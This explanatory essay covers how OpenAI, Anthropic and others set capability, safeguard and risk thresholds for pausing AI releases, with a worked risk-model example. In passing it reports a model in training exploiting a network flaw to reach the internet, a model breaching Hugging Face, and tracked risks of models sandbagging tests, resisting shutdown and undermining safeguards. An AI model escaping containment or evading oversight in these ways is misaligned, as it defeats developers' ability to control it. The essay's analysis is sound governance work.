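# Choosing the capability and safety thresholds that make AI developers pause a release

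## What is a pause threshold, and what does it pause?

A pause threshold is any stated condition that, once met, requires a developer to hold back a release, an internal use or a training run. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set these thresholds in published safety frameworks, which commit them to test new models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. Most pause thresholds are capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do or help someone do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers set the condition in advance because a company with a finished product has strong incentives to find the remaining risk acceptable, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues.

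### One threshold, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what the tools of 2021 could have given the same person. OpenAI worries that terrorist attacks with known agents would become more likely and more frequent. The framework covers only severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

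OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies, because testing for this directly would mean helping people build weapons. The tests cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would try to get as much out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to draw it out.

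Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance at which the model may have reached High. This is an alert threshold, so reaching it leads to closer study but doesn't by itself establish that the model is High. The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI insiders whom the company's leadership appoints to one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the High threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve a wet-lab study, outside evaluators, or experts who try to get harmful help from the model.

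If the advisory group concludes that the model has reached High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company compiles a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways this release could lead to the harm, matches each with protections and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use closely enough to catch abusers in time, or limit access to people it has reason to trust. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and need not wait for the group's recommendation, though the company's board of directors may reverse the decision.

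OpenAI can delay a release twice, first while it investigates an ambiguous test result and again while it finishes safeguards that its own advisers find inadequate. Both steps depend so heavily on judgement that two honest reviewers could read the same reports and reach opposite decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and that OpenAI never makes clear how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

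### What a threshold can measure

A developer can base a pause threshold on a capability or on something else. The options differ in how closely they track harm and how early anyone can know them, and those that track harm more closely tend to be known later.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The developer knows this figure before training starts because it has to plan and pay for the run. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to identify models that may pose systemic risk. But computation is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less computation than expected, while some very large models may have only benign abilities. Koessler and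 colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm, but they can only be applied later, because testers need a trained model or at least a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). They are still a proxy for harm, because the same ability does more or less damage depending on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared.

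A safeguard threshold is a minimum standard of protection, or of model behaviour, that a developer must show before work may proceed. Testers can check it only once there are protections to attack, which is usually late in the process. OpenAI's framework also includes safeguard thresholds. The company commits to choosing, for every safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training itself. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

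The last kind is the risk threshold, a limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk is what people actually care about, but it is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because an estimate has to combine the model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the state of the outside world. For AI, such estimates are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Current practice at least partly matches this recommendation, since capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks, according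 to the Frontier Model Forum.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests basing shared industry thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers can track perplexity during training, so it could give an earlier indication of capability. Like compute, however, it is a somewhat imprecise measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch.

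### More protection, or a full stop

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually adds protections and pauses only if they are late or insufficient. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a common structure in which a company defines the capabilities that would be too dangerous without further protection. If a model reaches them, the company adds that protection, or stalls if it proves insufficient. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls this an if-then commitment. In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, a model with capability X must have mitigations Y in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Google DeepMind's first framework was similar. If a model reached the company's test thresholds before the mitigations were ready,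 the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols.

A pause therefore requires both a dangerous ability and safeguards that aren't ready. A company that starts on its safeguards early enough could cross several thresholds without pausing, and OpenAI promises to begin this work as soon as a model looks likely to cross one. Karnofsky sees the two-part condition as a strength, because it gives companies a reason to plan ahead and burdens them little when their models lack the ability. But the decision to pause then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is less clear-cut than whether a model passed a test.

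OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to an outright stop. For all three areas, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the framework, and the halt lasts only until the company writes one and meets it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards with which the company would release it. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the framework was under revision.

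### What stops, and what starts it again

The risks a pause reduces depend on which activity the developer suspends. Holding back a release keeps a model away from malicious customers, but it doesn't prevent thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the model from misbehaving while the company's own staff use it. OpenAI therefore requires security controls for High models during development. For High models in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale internal use. Stopping a training run keeps a model from growing more capable, but thieves can still steal existing copies. Under Karnofsky's example commitment, which goes further than most, a developer that cannot secure a model with the dangerous ability should not even store it.

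In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The same year brought pauses at different points along this path:

- **Release.** OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.
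- **Work before release.** In August OpenAI paused work on the earlier Astra model when it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).
- **Training.** In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and followed an incident in which a model in training used a flaw in a network configuration to get limited access to the internet.

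A containment failure, not a test score, triggered the September halt. Containment falls under safeguards rather than capabilities. A pause can also happen without an incident. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any safety incident.

A pause usually ends when the developer improves its safeguards. For a High model at OpenAI, it can end once the advisory group is confident in the safeguards and the leadership agrees. It can also end if a deep dive shows that the model never reached the threshold. Alternatively, the company can choose a graded response between full release and full pause, such as giving access only to vetted users. OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which allows the company to relax its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival has already released a comparable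 model with weaker ones. The framework sets no minimum or maximum length for a pause.

### Two ways of being wrong

A developer that has to choose between releasing and pausing can make two different mistakes.

| | Developer releases | Developer pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is safe to release** | Correct release | False alarm |
| **Model is dangerous to release** | Miss | Correct pause |

"Safe" and "dangerous" here describe the model together with the safeguards it would have on the day of release. A model can therefore be safe even if it is far above a capability threshold, and a company that holds back a safe model has raised a false alarm. The table shows only all-or-nothing choices, so a graded response falls between its two columns.

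OpenAI says that it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". High precision means that few of the alarms are false, and high recall means that the tests miss few dangerous models. Both are hard to check against experience. Harm may reveal a miss, but a dangerous model that nobody misuses looks the same as a safe one. False alarms are even harder to identify, because if the company adds safeguards before releasing the model, nobody learns what it would have done without them.

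### Where the idea came from

The first company policies of this kind appeared in 2023, when Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The beta version graded models' risk from low to critical. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue to develop only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024.

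Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies committed there to setting thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and to publishing their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company could decide where to set its thresholds and could define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model would operate.

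Much of the practice's vocabulary comes from Karnofsky's primer, including the word "tripwire," meaning a capability that triggers a commitment made in advance. He presented the approach as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive, because it requires strong protections once those abilities appear and little more than testing until then.

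Karnofsky's second Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), discusses how to choose tripwires. In his view, a good tripwire is a capability that AI might reach fairly soon and that could plausibly lead to harm. The protections it requires should be hard to build, because developers can adopt easy ones right away. The potential damage should also be very large, and he looked for either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, the damage avoided should exceed the cost of the protections, including the cost of delaying or restricting beneficial uses, and he calls this a high bar.

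Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that did well might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could then rule it out, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly. He observed that the companies' own tripwires came with little explanation of how they were chosen. He did not blame the companies for this, since thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving.

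## Where have developers drawn the lines?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe many of the same dangerous abilities, but they now disagree about what a company must do once a model has one. OpenAI's rules still require it to stop development when a model reaches the highest capability level, at least until it has worked out how to protect such a model. In 2023 Anthropic made a broader promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it turned the most demanding parts into recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone.

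Three documents set out these rules. OpenAI's are the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
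|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Remaining risk above acceptable levels, judged with the help of three capability tiers | Four thresholds for what models can do or how people use them |
| **Required response** | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Further mitigation before deployment | Anthropic's own planned protections, with stronger ones recommended to the industry |
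| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The same leadership, with board oversight | Anthropic, which aims to have outsiders review its reasoning |
| **Promise to pause** | Yes, for release at High and for development at Critical | Yes, for deployment | No unconditional promise |
| **Effect of rivals' conduct** | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | No provision | Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that rivals do the same |

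### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria, which it based in part on the framework of its rival Meta. OpenAI requires the risk to be:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
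- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A capability has to meet all five criteria, so the list is short. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, partly because it believes many of the dangers call for remedies across society. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of "research categories", because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That tier also includes a model's ability to act alone over long periods, copy itself and resist shutdown, deliberately underperform on tests, and undermine safeguards.

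Research categories have no High or Critical level, so they can't stop a release directly, but they can make other thresholds harder to satisfy. If a model underperforms on purpose, testers must work around this or use a cautious upper estimate of what it would have scored. A model that reaches High or Critical in any tracked area also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, measurable things that might go wrong. The objection is most convincing against the second criterion, measurability, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI concedes that some of its research categories could contribute to severe harm but that nobody can yet measure them rigorously. It has promised to study these dangers, but it hasn't said what level of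 them would make it stop.

### High and Critical

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". Its thresholds are more specific than these general definitions.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top class on the US disease-control agency's list; or, connected to equipment, it completes the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention |
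| **Cybersecurity** | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
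| **AI self-improvement** | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research. Signs of this are a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Reaching the High level has lighter consequences for self-improvement than for the other two areas, because security controls are the only specific requirement OpenAI lists. OpenAI presents the High level of self-improvement mainly as advance notice, a point by which it should have made significant progress on the research and security that a Critical model would require.

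The two signs of Critical self-improvement would also appear at different times. OpenAI calls the research speed-up a "lagging indicator" and would have to observe it for months to be sure. By then, the model would already have helped build its successors. The superhuman research agent is the earlier sign, but a vaguer one, because OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" or say which research tasks it would use to test for it.

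OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified a standard for safeguards. Taken alone, this would let work resume once the standard was written, but a separate rule requires adequate safeguards while development continues. OpenAI gives examples of protections for High models but none for Critical ones, so in April 2025 nobody could have said how long a halt would last.

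### How much protection is enough

To judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, what harm that capability could cause, and how well the safeguards work. It also considers how much risk other companies' released models already pose.

To show that its safeguards suffice, OpenAI has to cover every plausible route to severe harm that it knows of. For misuse, it can rely on refusals, monitoring or restricted access. It can cite evidence such as the resources testers needed to break through these safeguards, or how quickly staff fixed a newly discovered weakness.

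For misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model can't carry out harmful tasks alone, that it has sound values, or that it reliably follows instructions which rule out harm. It can also rely on supervision that detects and stops harmful actions, or on a system that gives the model no means of taking them. A single argument can be enough for a given route to harm, so some safety cases may depend on the model behaving well and others on containing a model that might not.

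None of these tests has a published pass mark. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right requirement for any level of danger, so the phrase gives little indication of what High models need. Thezvi doubts that ordinary layers of protection will be enough for High models, let alone Critical ones. Outside readers cannot predict from OpenAI's wording whether a particular safeguard would end a pause, though a company could answer that attackers adapt too quickly for a fixed pass mark to stay useful. OpenAI also asks the advisory group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours smaller fixes over long delays when both would work.

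OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped its earlier commitment not to release any model above "medium risk", and left the decision to judgement instead. Fortune (2025) reported this as a retreat, but the change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on these protected models, a practice it called flawed, and chose to examine each safeguard more thoroughly.

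### When a rival goes first

Before OpenAI can use its marginal-risk clause, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements in that area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

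The clause also applies to Critical models, and Fortune noted that OpenAI would consider releasing one if a rival had already released a similar model. OpenAI would have to protect its model better than the rival does, but that is a weak limit if the rival has almost no protections. Most of the restraint therefore comes from OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. That judgement is hard to get right because a second dangerous model may reach people who never had access to the first, or may be better at something the first did badly.

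A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decision when OpenAI doesn't use the clause. Its advisory group already counts the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. If that risk rises, safeguards that previously looked inadequate might look adequate, because the new model adds less to the danger. OpenAI promises a public announcement when it uses the clause, but makes no such promise about the group's routine assessments.

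### The promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra apparently reached that level first. The company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. The announcement of Astra's Critical rating linked to the 2025 framework, and on 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for training.

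In the meantime, OpenAI has introduced new rules through announcements. One requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Constantin reports that automated classifiers check each token (a small piece of text) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that this requires roughly 20% more computation. In November, OpenAI added that it considers training frontier models without live internet access responsible, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security.

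OpenAI's monitoring rule sets the line by comparison with an existing model. Its staff can probably apply that more easily than a line based on what a novice could do with a model's help. Outsiders learn less from it, since "as capable as Sol" doesn't specify which harm the company has in mind. The rule also addresses a weakness in the 2025 framework, where most of the detailed requirements apply at deployment. OpenAI hadn't released the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it wasn't monitoring the model because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

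### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still began by restating this commitment.

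Anthropic changed the details around the promise several times. It grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached certain capability thresholds required an upgrade to the third level, ASL-3. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late. The company argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, poorer tests. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its threshold for automated AI research into one for replacing entry-level researchers and another for dramatically speeding up progress.

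A company can weaken a pause threshold without changing its promise to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic somewhat weakened its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. A model at the threshold still needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic could proceed.

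On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0, which followed two weeks later, separates the protections Anthropic plans to provide whatever its rivals do from those it thinks every leading developer should provide. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", because a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Any company is free to decide whether to pause, and the original policy was valuable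 because it limited that freedom.

Anthropic partly replaced the old commitment with public reporting. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" but targets it will publicly grade itself against. It also publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Since version 3.2, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, can request external reviews of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

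GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It treats the new reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both the argument and the concern seem right. A promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure was worth less than it appeared, but now that the promise is gone, nobody can hold the company to it when the pressure comes.

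### What Anthropic does and what it recommends

The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry depends on the threshold. It is small for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which include automated filters on conversations, checks on trusted users and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

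The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is wider for new kinds of weapons. This threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, concerns models that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to making such a weapon. It covers attacks at least as destructive as COVID-19, by a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such a team would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen model weights. That would probably require security at about level four of the think tank RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to these threats, but it doesn't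 say that it expects to meet its own recommendation.

Another threshold covers systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. This threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do, so a developer could cross it by giving an existing system more access. Anthropic recommends a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, and expects to be able to make one.

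For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, records of all critical development activity, and systematic checks of how its models behave. It recommends that developers go further and be able to argue that no user, even one backed by the most powerful states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should be able to argue the same about their own staff, including the chief executive.

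In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on competitors. It starts with its own plans and aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations as well when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI starts with its full requirements and may lower them if a rival is careless. If neither company can tell what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's stricter rules stay in place and Anthropic's do not take effect.

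OpenAI has since made a proposal closer to Anthropic's. In its 30 November statement, it called for common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants the first threshold to be based mainly on how well people can monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also wants a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Unlike Anthropic's recommendations, OpenAI's proposals don't replace the company's existing promise to halt, although the unpublished rewrite could still change that promise.

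### Words and numbers

Most of these thresholds are descriptions, such as "meaningful" help or "reasonably hardened" targets. Companies also use numbers, but these may affect where the line falls less than they seem to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Its Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Despite this much lower figure, it keeps almost the same wording for the upper capability levels in biology and the top level in cybersecurity.

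Numbers are more useful where they describe the capability itself. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they double the pace of AI progress. In its example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

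Anthropic clarified this definition in version 3.1 because readers could have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. The clearer version still requires judgement, because the company may act on a doubling it only expects, and it must decide whether AI, rather than more staff or computing power, could plausibly account for much of that doubling.

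OpenAI's corresponding figure for Critical self-improvement is a fivefold acceleration over the 2024 pace, lasting several months. Anthropic's twofold threshold would probably be reached first, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because their baselines differ. Reaching Anthropic's threshold would commit the company to its planned security, monitoring and reporting, while reaching OpenAI's would require a halt.

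## How is a capability threshold derived from a level of acceptable harm?

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe a dangerous ability without stating how much risk the company would accept from a model just below the line. A developer could also work in the other direction, by first deciding how much risk is acceptable and then working out which ability would exceed it. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps:

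1. Set a risk threshold, such as a maximum number of expected deaths per year.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to that harm and estimates how likely each path is.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. This becomes the capability threshold.

In 2024, developers already did some risk modelling, but they mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because other factors may keep the harm from happening.

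The first step also requires deciding which harms count. A limit that covers only one kind of attack should be stricter than a limit on all of them, because the other kinds add to the total harm. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The same reasoning applies to the number of AI models. If each model is allowed to add two expected deaths a year, ten models could add twenty.

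A developer also has to choose a baseline for measuring a model's effect. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds, and would express it as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They leave open whether the baseline should include AI models already available. If every company includes its rivals' models, each can point to the others to justify its own recklessness.

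### What other industries accept

The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours amounts to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to any one member of the public. They consider a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

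Many regulators set the acceptable risk of an individual's death at 1 in a million per year, but they agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The more lenient figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

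Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific advances.

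Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, also look to nuclear power and aviation for lessons on managing AI risk. Those industries' procedures are easier to borrow than their numbers, because an hour of flight and a year of running a reactor are natural units of exposure, while an AI developer has to decide whether to count risk per model, per company or per year. The developer must also count harm worldwide, since its customers and their victims could be anywhere.

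### An invented example

Every number in this example is fictional. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, that each makes one attempt, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is therefore

20 × 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 2 per year.

Suppose a new AI model is allowed to add at most 2 expected deaths per year. With 20 attempts per year and 1,000 deaths per success, each group's chance of success can rise by at most 2 ÷ (20 × 1,000), or 1 in 10,000. The model reaches the limit when it raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

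The developer's experts estimate that attackers using the model would succeed 5 times in 10,000. The model would then add 20 × 4/10,000 × 1,000 = 8 expected deaths a year, four times the limit, so the developer should hold it back until better safeguards reduce the risk. But nobody knows exactly how many groups would try. The table shows how the result changes if the true number is ten times smaller or larger.

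| Groups per year | Success rate at the limit | Expected deaths the model adds per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 in 10,000 | 0.8 | Release |
| 20 | 2 in 10,000 | 8 | Pause |
| 200 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 80 | Pause |

If there are 2 groups instead of 20, the maximum acceptable success rate is more than five times higher, and the same model becomes safe to release. The developer may struggle to estimate the number of groups, because companies know what their models can do but governments hold most of the intelligence about attackers.

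The choice of limit can matter even more. In this example, a limit of two extra deaths per year permits an additional attack with 1,000 deaths about once every 500 years, which is 2,000 times as often as the British limit for dangerous substances allows. To meet the British limit, the model could raise the success rate only from 1 to 1.0005 in 10,000, a change too small for any practical test to detect. A developer that adopted an industrial limit for disasters would probably have to treat any measurable help to attackers as too much.

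### From a success rate to an ability

The calculation so far gives a success rate, but a capability threshold has to describe what the model can do. To connect the two, a risk model divides the attack into stages and multiplies their probabilities. In the invented example, the groups might have a 50% chance of making a sound plan, then a 1% chance of producing the agent, then a 2% chance of spreading it:

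50% × 1% × 2% = 1 in 10,000.

Even a model that made every plan perfect would only double the overall rate, to 2 in 10,000. Raising the chance of producing the agent from 1% to 2% would have the same effect. The developer should therefore pay most attention to help with production, where a small improvement is enough to reach the limit. It also has to consider abilities together, because a model that raised planning to 75% and production to 1.5% would exceed the limit, at 2.25 in 10,000, although neither improvement would do so alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also notes that a capability below the level of concern may become worrying in combination with another.

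Multiplying the probabilities of the stages assumes that attackers have only one way to pass each stage. If they can obtain an agent by several routes, they fail at that stage only if every route fails. Two independent routes with a 2% chance of success each give them almost a 4% chance of passing the stage, so a risk model that includes only one route underestimates the danger.

### Cyberattacks, with numbers

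*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks, where there are at least some records of past harm. It presents nine risk models, covering attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage when they succeed.

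To connect these quantities to AI capabilities, Murray and colleagues used tasks from two standard tests of hacking ability. They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones, then estimate how likely an attacker with that system would be to complete each stage. They repeatedly sampled values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage. Given a limit on damage, a developer could use these results to find the hardest task a model may solve before the risk becomes too high. Murray and colleagues did not set such a limit.

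In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the estimated damage fell, partly because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the worst outcomes.

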